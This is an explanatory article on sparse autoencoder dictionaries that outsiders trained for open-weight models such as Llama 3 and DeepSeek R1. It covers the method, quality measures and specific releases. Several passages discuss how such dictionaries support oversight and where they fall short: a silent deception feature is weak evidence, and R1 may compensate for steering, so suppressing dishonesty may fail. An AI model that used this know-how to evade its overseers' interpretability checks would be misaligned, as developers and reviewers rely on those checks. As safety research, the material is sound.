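# Sparse dictionaries trained by outsiders on large open-weight language models, and what they can replace

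## What is a sparse dictionary, and why might it matter who trained it?

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal activity of a large language model. It is a list of directions, from a few hundred to many millions, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. A simple neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns the list from recordings of the model's activity. Anyone who can obtain the model's trained parameters (its weights) can train such a dictionary, not just the company that built the model. For example, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024, describes a dictionary that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained on a model built by Meta.

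### Activations and why they are hard to read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one point inside the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers that read from and add to one running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start and the outputs of every layer so far. In large models, the residual stream can be tens of thousands of numbers long.

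Elhage and colleagues give a reason to doubt that each of those numbers has a meaning of its own. Someone could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual coordinates have no special status. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

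Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are hard to interpret one at a time because they usually respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This can work because few properties are present on any one token, so the combinations seldom interfere with each other. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and in 2024 Goodfire still called the evidence for it outside toy models relatively limited.

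If the hypothesis is roughly right, there should be more directions than dimensions, with only a few directions in use at a time. Bricken and colleagues searched for these directions in the neurons of one layer. Most later work uses the residual stream, and *LangFIR* (2026) gives the usual reason, that activations there are easier to interpret than those elsewhere.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

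A sparse autoencoder takes an activation $x$, turns it into a longer list $z$ of feature strengths, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ has $d$ numbers and $z$ has $m$, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. In the first line, the encoder, each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. In the second line, the decoder, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. Strictly speaking, the dictionary is the set of decoder columns, though people often use the word for the whole autoencoder.

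Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a given training method and dictionary size, making the features sparser typically makes the reconstruction of the activations less faithful.

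Three methods of enforcing sparsity account for most of the dictionaries in use:

- L1 sets $S(z)$ to the sum of the feature strengths and uses a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) as $\sigma$, so that training pushes weak features down to nothing.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, zeroes anything below it, leaves anything above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features.

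L1, the oldest of these methods, penalizes a feature for how strongly it is active as well as for being active, so it weakens features that ought to be active. TopK avoids this but activates the same number of features for every token, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but it is awkward to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect, which leaves the training algorithm no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate a slope from the activations very close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, their JumpReLU dictionaries rebuilt activations at least as faithfully as TopK ones at equal sparsity.

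### An example by hand

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, $x = (1.9,\ 1.7,\ 3.0)$, and the dictionary has five features. To keep the arithmetic short, each encoder row equals the matching decoder column, the constant vectors are zero, and the dictionary uses TopK with $k = 2$. For each feature, the encoder multiplies $x$ by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results.

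| Feature | Direction | Encoder result | Strength after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

Features 3 and 4 survive. The decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{x} = 3.0 \times (0, 0, 1) + 2.5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.5,\ 2.0,\ 3.0)$$

The error is $x - \hat{x} = (0.4,\ -0.3,\ 0)$, and its squared length is $0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25$. Here two strengths represent three numbers, which saves little, but in a real model a few dozen or a few hundred strengths represent thousands of numbers.

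The same example shows the defect of L1. Suppose only features 3 and 4 are active and $\lambda = 0.2$. With strengths of 3.0 and 2.5, the loss is $0.25 + 0.2 \times 5.5 = 1.35$. Lowering them to 2.9 and 2.4 raises the squared error to 0.27 but cuts the penalty from 1.1 to 1.06, so the loss falls to 1.33. Because training minimizes the loss, it makes the strengths slightly too low.

A plain ReLU has a related problem. It could silence features 1, 2 and 5 by subtracting 2 from every encoder result, but this would also reduce features 3 and 4 to 1.0 and 0.5 and raise the squared error to 8.25. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 silences the same three features and leaves the other two unchanged.

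### Measures of quality

The width of a dictionary is the number of features in it, five in the example. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 at OpenAI. Width can overstate the number of working features, because some stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in this sense without countermeasures. Their 16-million-feature dictionary, trained with countermeasures, had 7% dead features.

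L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In the example it is exactly 2, because TopK fixes it. An L0 that is too high gives a long and muddled description of each token. A very low L0 is also risky, because a badly chosen L0 makes the features themselves incorrect, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues.

Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. It compares the reconstruction error with the error of a lazy baseline that always guesses the average activation $\bar{x}$:

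$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. If the average activation in the example were zero, the share for that one token would be $0.25 / 15.5$, or about 1.6%. Many papers report the complement, the fraction of variance explained.

A small unexplained share does not guarantee that the dictionary has captured what the model uses. A stricter test replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running model and measures how much worse its predictions become. With Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary, the predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Another common scale measures how much better the predictions are than when the activation is set to zero, and the same dictionary scores 98.2% on it. That figure is correct but misleading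 on its own, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well.

One measure can also improve while another barely changes. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared target L0 values of 80 and 160 on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The higher L0 made little difference to the variance explained but generally preserved the model's predictions better.

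### Labels and steering

The directions, or features, that training produces have no names. There are thousands or millions of them, too many for people to inspect, so most projects have another language model name them. In a typical procedure, Goodfire collects passages that activate each feature, from weakly to strongly, asks Anthropic's model Claude what they have in common, and uses the answer as the label. A label is scored by testing whether a model can use it to tell a passage that activates the feature from one that does not.

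Labels made this way help people search a dictionary, but they are unreliable evidence of what a feature represents. Goodfire found that its procedure struggled with many of the most influential features, because these often fire on punctuation or formatting tokens. The labelling model then describes the token itself and misses whatever information the language model has stored there. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on transformers with random, untrained weights still received plausible labels. A plausible label therefore does not show that a feature reflects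 anything the model has learned.

Stronger evidence comes from checking a feature against an outside criterion and then intervening on it. Bricken and colleagues did both for a feature that seemed to detect Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they set the feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. The neuron that best matched the feature's activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so searching through single neurons would have missed the feature.

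Steering means changing the model's output by raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. Goodfire decodes the altered feature strengths with the dictionary, then adds back the original error to preserve whatever the dictionary failed to capture. In the hand example, doubling feature 4 from 2.5 to 5.0 changes the activation from $(1.9,\ 1.7,\ 3.0)$ to $(3.4,\ 3.7,\ 3.0)$, and the remaining layers use the new activation. Goodfire reports that some features steer the model reliably while others that look very similar do little or nothing, and that suppressing a behaviour often requires lowering several near-duplicate features at once.

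### Who trained the dictionary

A developer release is a dictionary published by the organisation that trained the model it describes. One example is the suite that He and colleagues at Alibaba built for Qwen3, Alibaba's own model family. A community dictionary is one trained by anybody else, whether a company, a nonprofit, a university or an individual, such as Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3. The two kinds use the same formulas and differ only in who trained them. A community dictionary may be better or worse than a developer's.

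Who trained a dictionary starts to matter when someone bases a safety claim on it. Developers already use dictionaries for this purpose. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists sparse autoencoder features among the methods it tried in its alignment assessment, the part of its testing that looks for misaligned behaviour. If a developer reports that a feature for deceiving the user stayed inactive throughout a set of tests, or that its dictionary contains no such feature, a reviewer has to decide how much weight to give that report.

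Without further checks, a silent feature is probably weak evidence that a concept is absent. Even the well-behaved Arabic feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" in a sample of text, where a different Arabic feature fired instead. A concept may also be in the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained, or be too rare for a dictionary of that width to include.

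A dictionary's contents also depend on the layer, text, width, sparsity and even random seed chosen by whoever trained it. Goodfire found that dictionaries trained on ordinary web text transferred less well to chat than one trained on chat logs, perhaps because many features that matter in conversation occur on tokens found only there. The publisher also decides which features others can see. Before its release, Goodfire filtered out a significant portion of the features it considered harmful and invited safety researchers to ask for them. That was a reasonable precaution, but a search of the public version could fail to find a feature only because Goodfire had removed it.

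A reviewer who relies on the developer's dictionary inherits all of these choices. Training another dictionary, or using one trained by a third party, replaces them with different choices, but either option requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but not those of a closed one. Gao and colleagues published a viewer for the features of their GPT-4 dictionary, so outsiders could browse what OpenAI had found. Without GPT-4's weights, however, they could not train a second dictionary to compare with it.

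When a model's weights are public, outsiders can train a second dictionary that the developer doesn't control. It is unclear how much this changes what a finding proves, because the second dictionary still describes the same model, usually by much the same method, and may share the first one's blind spots. Cost may also limit what outsiders can train. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and they trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens.

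## Which dictionaries have outsiders trained on Llama 3 and DeepSeek models?

EleutherAI, OpenMOSS and Goodfire trained most of the public dictionaries for these models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* (2024), a set for Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters), on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It comes from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, and is separate from the suite that He and colleagues at Alibaba built for Qwen3. Goodfire covered larger models, Llama 3.3 70B in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). OpenMOSS also trained dictionaries for a small model that DeepSeek derived from R1. These can be browsed on the website Neuronpedia,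 on the page *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*.

| Trainer | Model | Layers | Width | L0 | Training data | Tokens | Licence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B | several, only layer 24 finished | 131,072 | not stated | RedPajama v2 | 8.5 billion (layer 24) | not stated | not stated |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | not stated (example: layer 23) | 131,072 | not stated | RedPajama v2 | 8.5 billion | not stated | not stated |
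| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | not stated (example: layer 23) | 262,144 | adjustable | RedPajama v2 | 8.5 billion | not stated | not stated |
| He and colleagues (OpenMOSS) | Llama 3.1 8B | all 32, at four points each | 32,768 and 131,072 | about 50 | SlimPajama | not stated in main text | not stated in main text | October 2024 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19 | not stated | 91 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | not stated | Llama 3.1 | January 2025 |
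| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 50 | 65,536 (from file size) | 121 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | not stated | Llama 3.3 | January 2025 |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1, two dictionaries | 37 | 28,672 (math) | 128 (math) | own reasoning data; OpenR1-Math | not stated | MIT | April 2025 |
| OpenMOSS, listed by Neuronpedia | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | include 15 and 23 | 32,768 | not listed | SlimPajama and OpenR1-Math | 800 million (layer 23, from folder name) | not listed | February 2025 |

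EleutherAI gives its dictionaries' widths only as multiples of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so "32x" in a repository's name means 131,072 features. The missing token counts are probably the most important gap in the table, because without them nobody can repeat the training exactly or judge whether a rare concept came up often enough for the dictionary to learn it.

### EleutherAI's sets for the 8B models

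EleutherAI trained its dictionaries on RedPajama, a public corpus that consists largely of web pages. It trained the first set on a sample of the original RedPajama corpus and released the set under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. On 9 July 2024, EleutherAI fixed an off-by-one error in that set's layer names. Such errors are easy to make because people can count layers from zero or from one, and can record the residual stream before or after a layer adds to it. Anyone comparing two dictionaries for "layer 19" therefore has to check that both describe the same point in the model.

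EleutherAI trained its later sets on a sample of RedPajama's second version, which contains about 8.5 billion tokens when split with Llama 3's tokenizer. The later set for Llama 3 8B is incomplete. EleutherAI reports on its model card (the description published with the files) that only the dictionary for layer 24 had finished training on all 8.5 billion tokens. The others were early checkpoints, or copies saved partway through training, and the last upload came at 7,000 steps. The card does not give the number of tokens per step, so a user cannot work out from it how much text those dictionaries had processed.

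A failed search for a feature in one of the unfinished layers is weaker evidence than a failed search in layer 24, because further training might have sharpened a blurred feature or produced one that was still missing at step 7,000. All the files load with the same short command, and only the card distinguishes the finished layers from the unfinished ones.

EleutherAI then trained two sets on Llama 3.1 8B with the same text. It organises both by hookpoint, the named place in the model from which software copies the activations. Both cards use the MLP of layer 23 as their example. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that contains the neurons, and the other part, attention, moves information between tokens. A dictionary for an MLP describes what the MLP adds at that layer, whereas a residual-stream dictionary describes the running total up to that point.

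The wider of the two sets has 262,144 features and uses MultiTopK, a training method that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced. MultiTopK trains the dictionary with several different numbers of active features at once, which EleutherAI explains lets the user choose the sparsity later.

### Llama Scope

Llama Scope (He et al.) is the most systematic of these releases. It includes dictionaries of two widths at each of four points in each of the model's 32 layers, 256 in all. Three of the points are the residual stream after the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. At the fourth, the dictionaries are transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. Because it describes what the MLP computes, it is useful for tracing how one feature leads to another.

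The text came from SlimPajama, another public corpus, in the original proportions of web pages, code, books and scientific papers. He and colleagues cut each document to 1,024 tokens and left out activations from the tokens that mark a document's start and end. Activations from one document tend to resemble each other, so the researchers mixed activations from many documents in a buffer before training.

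They made three changes to the TopK method:

- Before selecting the top features, He and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of the feature's decoder column, because the product is what the feature actually contributes to the reconstruction. A feature with strength 1 and a column of length 3 contributes more than one with strength 2 and a column of length 1.
- Training starts with 4,096 active features per token and reduces the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run. When He and colleagues fixed the number at 50 from the start, some features did not activate until halfway through training.
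- After training, they replace the fixed number with a threshold that leaves 50 features active on average. The result works like a JumpReLU dictionary, and one strong feature can no longer push out another.

He and colleagues tested the suite on 50 million tokens held out from training. Compared with L1 dictionaries, TopK dictionaries cut L0 from around 150 to 50 while matching or slightly improving the reconstruction. The residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than those at the other three points. In the paper's plots, the dictionaries for layers 7, 15 and 23 explain between 64% and 76% of the variance.

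Those percentages probably make the dictionaries look better than the usual measure would. He et al. divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, whereas the usual definition divides it by the squared distance from the average activation. If the squared error averages 30, the variation around the average is 60, and the average activation has a squared length of 40, the unexplained share is 30/60, or 50%, on the usual definition but 30/(60 + 40), or 30%, on theirs. The gap depends on how far the average activation lies from zero.

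When He and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 15 with the wider dictionary's reconstruction, the prediction loss rose by 0.162. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by a geometric average of about 15%. That is a noticeable drop for changing a single layer, and replacing several layers at once would probably do more damage.

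To check whether the features made sense, He and colleagues sampled 128 from each of six narrower dictionaries, three TopK and three L1. For each feature, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, described the pattern, and scored its consistency from 1 to 5. TopK and L1 features scored about the same. About 10% of the features had no discernible pattern, according to both GPT-4o's scores and a manual check. The test covers only the strongest activations, and a feature can be much less consistent when it is weakly active.

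Comparing the two widths gives users some idea of what a narrow dictionary misses. At layer 15, the wider dictionary has a feature that activates only on Brexit. The closest match in the narrower dictionaries is a general feature for historical movements. Someone who searched only the narrow version for Brexit could conclude that the model has no separate representation of it, when the dictionary was too narrow to include one. This single example doesn't show how often such misses happen.

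He and colleagues trained dictionaries on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not tuned to follow instructions, and tested whether they transferred to the tuned version. They said they wanted to spare other researchers from repeating the training. They released the dictionaries along with their software for training, interpretation and visualization.

### Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama

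Goodfire trained dictionaries on fewer layers and larger models. It used its earliest Llama dictionary, for Llama 3 8B, in a public demonstration, but that dictionary is not among the six models on its Hugging Face page. The two Llama dictionaries that anyone can download cover layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, both in the Instruct versions that Meta tuned for conversation.

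Goodfire trained both dictionaries on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, because chat logs had worked better than web text in its earlier work. This makes the dictionaries well suited to studying how the models talk to users, but it could leave them weak on topics people seldom raise in chat. However, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports biomedical, physics and programming clusters and describes the range of concepts as surprisingly broad.

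Goodfire does not give the width of the 70B dictionary on the model card or in the announcement, but the size of the file reveals it. Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* contains one file of 4.3 GB, and Hugging Face identifies its contents as 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder needs two matrices, an encoder and a decoder. With 65,536 features, the matrices take up

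$$65{,}536 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \times 4\ \text{bytes} = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296\ \text{bytes} \approx 4.3\ \text{GB}$$

The two constant vectors add only about 0.3 MB. Because 4.3 GB is a rounded figure, any width from about 64,900 to 66,400 would fit, but 65,536 is the natural choice because it is exactly eight times the number of dimensions. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features, including dead ones, before release. Deleting that share of 65,536 would have shrunk the file to about 4.1 GB, so Goodfire probably blanked those entries instead of deleting them.

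Goodfire built these dictionaries mainly for steering, and it evaluated them accordingly. It raised features to produce behaviours such as melancholy or talking like a pirate on a range of prompts, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each response from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. McGrath and colleagues describe one example in detail. They asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a pirate feature:

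| Steering strength | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | a few elements of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | full change of style |
| 0.6 | most facts still correct, except the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | many facts wrong, some restated in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | every factual claim wrong |

At a steering strength of 1.4, the Claude model that graded the responses still scored them highly, because its instructions covered coherence and style but not accuracy. McGrath and colleagues present this as a pitfall of automatic grading. A high steering score for these dictionaries is therefore not evidence that the rest of the model's behaviour was preserved.

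Steering also influenced the design. In Goodfire's experience, narrow, very sparse dictionaries from the middle of a model work best for steering, while detecting a concept in text probably calls for wider ones from early or late layers. A reviewer checking whether a model represents deception has a detection problem, so a dictionary designed for steering may not be the best one to search.

Goodfire's downloadable file contains the features' directions but not their labels. Goodfire directed users to its own online service for the labels, but by February 2026 it had retired its demonstration interface and its API, through which other programs used the dictionaries. Neuronpedia has since added the 70B dictionary to its site with automatically generated labels, so readers can still search it by topic.

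### Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as the largest Llama model in the table. Goodfire published two dictionaries for layer 37 of R1 in April 2025.

One of Goodfire's two R1 dictionaries covers general reasoning. Goodfire trained it on R1's activations over a reasoning dataset that it assembled and published, apparently the collection of about 27,300 rows on its Hugging Face page. The other covers mathematics and uses OpenR1-Math, an existing public dataset. The math dictionary takes activations of 7,168 numbers, has four times as many features (28,672), and keeps 128 active per token, according to the settings file of Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. The general dictionary must have at least 24,187 features, because Goodfire published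 an example of its feature number 24,186 and numbering normally starts at zero.

These dictionaries are small relative to the model. The R1 math dictionary has four features for every dimension of the model, while Llama Scope's wide version has 32 for every dimension of a much smaller model. Goodfire still found features for behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach to a problem and tries another.

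Few researchers have the hardware to run R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the passages that most strongly activate each feature. Someone with an ordinary computer can use these to look up what a feature responds to, but not to steer the model or test new text. As with Llama Scope's automatic scores, looking only at the strongest examples may make a feature seem more consistent than it is.

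Goodfire notes on the model card that the version of the "logic" dictionary it first uploaded was incorrect, and that it uploaded the right one on 17 April. It does not explain what was wrong with the first file. "Logic" appears to be another name for the general reasoning dictionary, since the release contains only that one and the math one. Anyone who downloaded the file before that date would need to replace it and repeat their analysis. A wrong dictionary can be hard to notice, because the software may load it without an error and still produce features and strengths. Measuring the reconstruction error on new text is a sensible first check, but for R1 that requires running the model.

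### Steering R1

Goodfire reported two ways in which R1 responded to steering differently from models the company had steered before. Both differences appeared in early experiments, and Goodfire had not yet systematically studied how often they occur or why.

Goodfire normally steers a model by changing a feature from the first token of its response onwards. With R1, steering worked only after the model had written an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such phrases were so common in R1's training that the model treats them as part of the prompt.

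Some evidence from inside the model supports this. Language models usually have attention sinks (tokens with far stronger activations than normal) at the start of a response. In R1, Goodfire found them towards the end of the opening phrase instead. The mix of active features also changed sharply between the prompt (including the opening phrase), the chain of thought and the final answer. Both observations fit the idea that R1's response effectively starts after the phrase, but neither proves that the training data caused this.

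The other finding is that raising some features too far in R1 made the model return to its original behaviour, and it became incoherent only at higher strengths still. When Goodfire raises a feature for dogs in an ordinary model, the output becomes more and more about dogs until it turns incoherent. The pirate experiment was similar, with the pirate style becoming dominant and the answers losing factual accuracy.

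Goodfire gives two demonstrations. In one, it raises a feature for division while R1 answers "What is 1024 times 2?", and R1 divides instead of multiplying. In the other, it raises a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" on a question about the meaning of life, and R1 spends less time thinking. In both, only some of the strengths Goodfire tried had the effect.

Goodfire tentatively suggests that R1 implicitly recognises that its internal state has become confused and corrects course, much as it backtracks from a failed line of reasoning, and that training on hard problems might reward this ability. This is plausible, but Goodfire reports no experiment that distinguishes it from other possible causes. It is also unclear whether the effect applies to reasoning models in general, since Goodfire compared only one with the ordinary models it happened to have steered.

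Whatever the explanation, these findings matter for anyone who uses steering as a test. If a reviewer raises a feature for deception and R1's answers stay the same, the feature may have no effect, or the reviewer may have steered too early or too strongly. A fair test would begin after the opening phrase and try a range of strengths. For safety, Goodfire concludes more broadly that if reasoning models can compensate for changes to their activations, suppressing something like dishonesty may take more sophisticated methods than lowering a feature.

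### Dictionaries for the smaller R1 models

DeepSeek also released smaller models under the R1 name, which it made by training existing open models on R1's output, a process called distillation. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, has the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, compared with 7,168 for R1, so a dictionary trained on it cannot be applied to R1. The dictionary's features describe a Llama model that learned to imitate R1's reasoning.

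OpenMOSS released Llama Scope R1 for this model in February 2025. According to Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*, the layer-23 dictionary has 32,768 features and uses JumpReLU. Its folder name suggests that it was trained on 400 million tokens of SlimPajama and another 400 million of OpenR1-Math. A layer-15 version's label lists only the mathematical data, so the dictionaries in this release were not all trained on the same text. Another community dictionary covers layer 19 of the same model and has an L0 of 93. Its trainer used the LMSYS conversations, as Goodfire did for Llama. EleutherAI trained a set for an even smaller distillation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

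Goodfire called its R1 dictionaries the first public ones for a "true reasoning model". Llama Scope R1, which covers a distilled model, is two months older, so the claim holds only if distilled models don't count as true reasoning models.

### Smaller Llama releases and research dictionaries

Individuals have also trained dictionaries on Llama models. Julius Han trained one for layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Neuronpedia's *Llama3-8B-IT* dates it to July 2024, the same month as EleutherAI's first set. *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* covers all 16 layers of a model small enough to run on a laptop, with 32,768 features per layer and 32 active per token.

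Researchers also train dictionaries for particular experiments. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares several training methods on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Its main experiments use only the dictionaries that explain more than 85% of the variance. Goodfire and OpenMOSS also have dictionaries for layer 19, so outsiders have now trained dictionaries for roughly the same part of the model on text from three different sources (chat logs, SlimPajama and the Pile).

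*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports dictionaries trained at the middle layer of each of ten models, including Llama 3.1 70B. The training text was 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles, less than a thousandth of what EleutherAI used. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, or about 82 million activations, so it repeated the same text about 16 times. That may suit a study of how training behaves across models, but it is a poor basis for searching a 70B model for rare concepts, because repeating a text adds no new concepts.

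### What Meta and DeepSeek have published

Meta has released a set of transcoders, which are close to a dictionary, for one of its own models. It trained the set, *TopK Transcoder Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, on RedPajama v2, the corpus that EleutherAI used. The licence prohibits commercial use.

The set came out of one research project at Meta's research laboratory FAIR and the University of Edinburgh, described in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning from its internal activity. They used the transcoders to graph which features influenced which during each reasoning step, then trained a classifier to tell the graphs of correct steps from those of incorrect ones.

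This makes the set a developer release in the strict sense, but a narrow one that covers one kind of component in one model and serves one method. It excludes the residual stream, where most people would look for a feature such as deception. Anyone who wants a general dictionary for Llama 3 still has to use a community one.

There is no known dictionary from DeepSeek. As of October 2026, Neuronpedia's list of releases includes none from the company, but the list also omits Meta's transcoders, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

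### Other developers' open models, and the newest large ones

Outsiders have also trained dictionaries on models other than Llama. Andy Arditi trained a set for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which Neuronpedia hosts. Goodfire published a single dictionary, made for a hackathon, for layer 15 of the same model. Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries for Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. David Chanin made those for the 7B version, and Bartosz Cywinski made those for the 32B version. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by dams2005, covers the variant of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering.

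Alibaba has its own suite of dictionaries for Qwen3. Adam Karvonen has also trained dictionaries for Qwen3, and other people have followed his settings. *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, from July 2026, is a dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer of Qwen3 8B. Its trainer used only about 100 million tokens and reports that the dictionary explains about 80% of the variance.

Some individuals have now trained dictionaries for every layer of medium-sized models, which only organisations did in 2024. Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, released dictionaries with 43,008 features each for all 60 layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. He had Claude and GPT-4o independently label only 50 features per layer, so most have no label. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, with each dictionary trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. Its trainer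 wanted the features to help speed up the model's output. A reviewer looking for features related to social behaviour, such as flattery, would have little reason to expect them in dictionaries trained on code, even ones that cover every layer.

Fewer public dictionaries exist for the largest models. Goodfire has explored the activations of Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Goodfire's Hugging Face page lists no dictionary for it. Neuronpedia lists none for DeepSeek V4, for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, or for GLM-5 from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Neuronpedia's list is incomplete, since it also omits Goodfire's R1 dictionaries, but no public dictionary for DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5 is known from other sources either.

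Outsiders have begun to study DeepSeek V4 with Jacobian lenses, which use the model's gradients to estimate how a small change in the activation at one layer would affect a later layer. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* is a collection of these lenses for a version of V4 with about 280 billion parameters. Its creator fitted them on 25 passages of at most 128 tokens each, or no more than 3,200 tokens in all, while EleutherAI trained its finished Llama dictionary on 8.5 billion. A lens therefore takes much less computation to make, but it does not produce a list of features that a reviewer could search for concepts such as deception.

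## How do community dictionaries compare with the ones developers publish?

Developers have published dictionaries for every layer of small and medium-sized models. The largest model in a developer's suite has 35 billion parameters. Outsiders have trained dictionaries on far larger models, including DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion parameters, but for only one layer of each.

The two main developer suites are Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, and Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba released in May 2026 for seven of its Qwen models.

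| Suite | Trained by | Largest model | Layers | Points in each layer | Widths | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | developer | 27B | all | four | 16,384 to about 1 million | mostly private |
| Qwen-Scope | developer | 35B | all | one | 32,768 to 131,072 | private |
| Llama Scope | outsiders | 8B | all | four | 32,768 and 131,072 | public |
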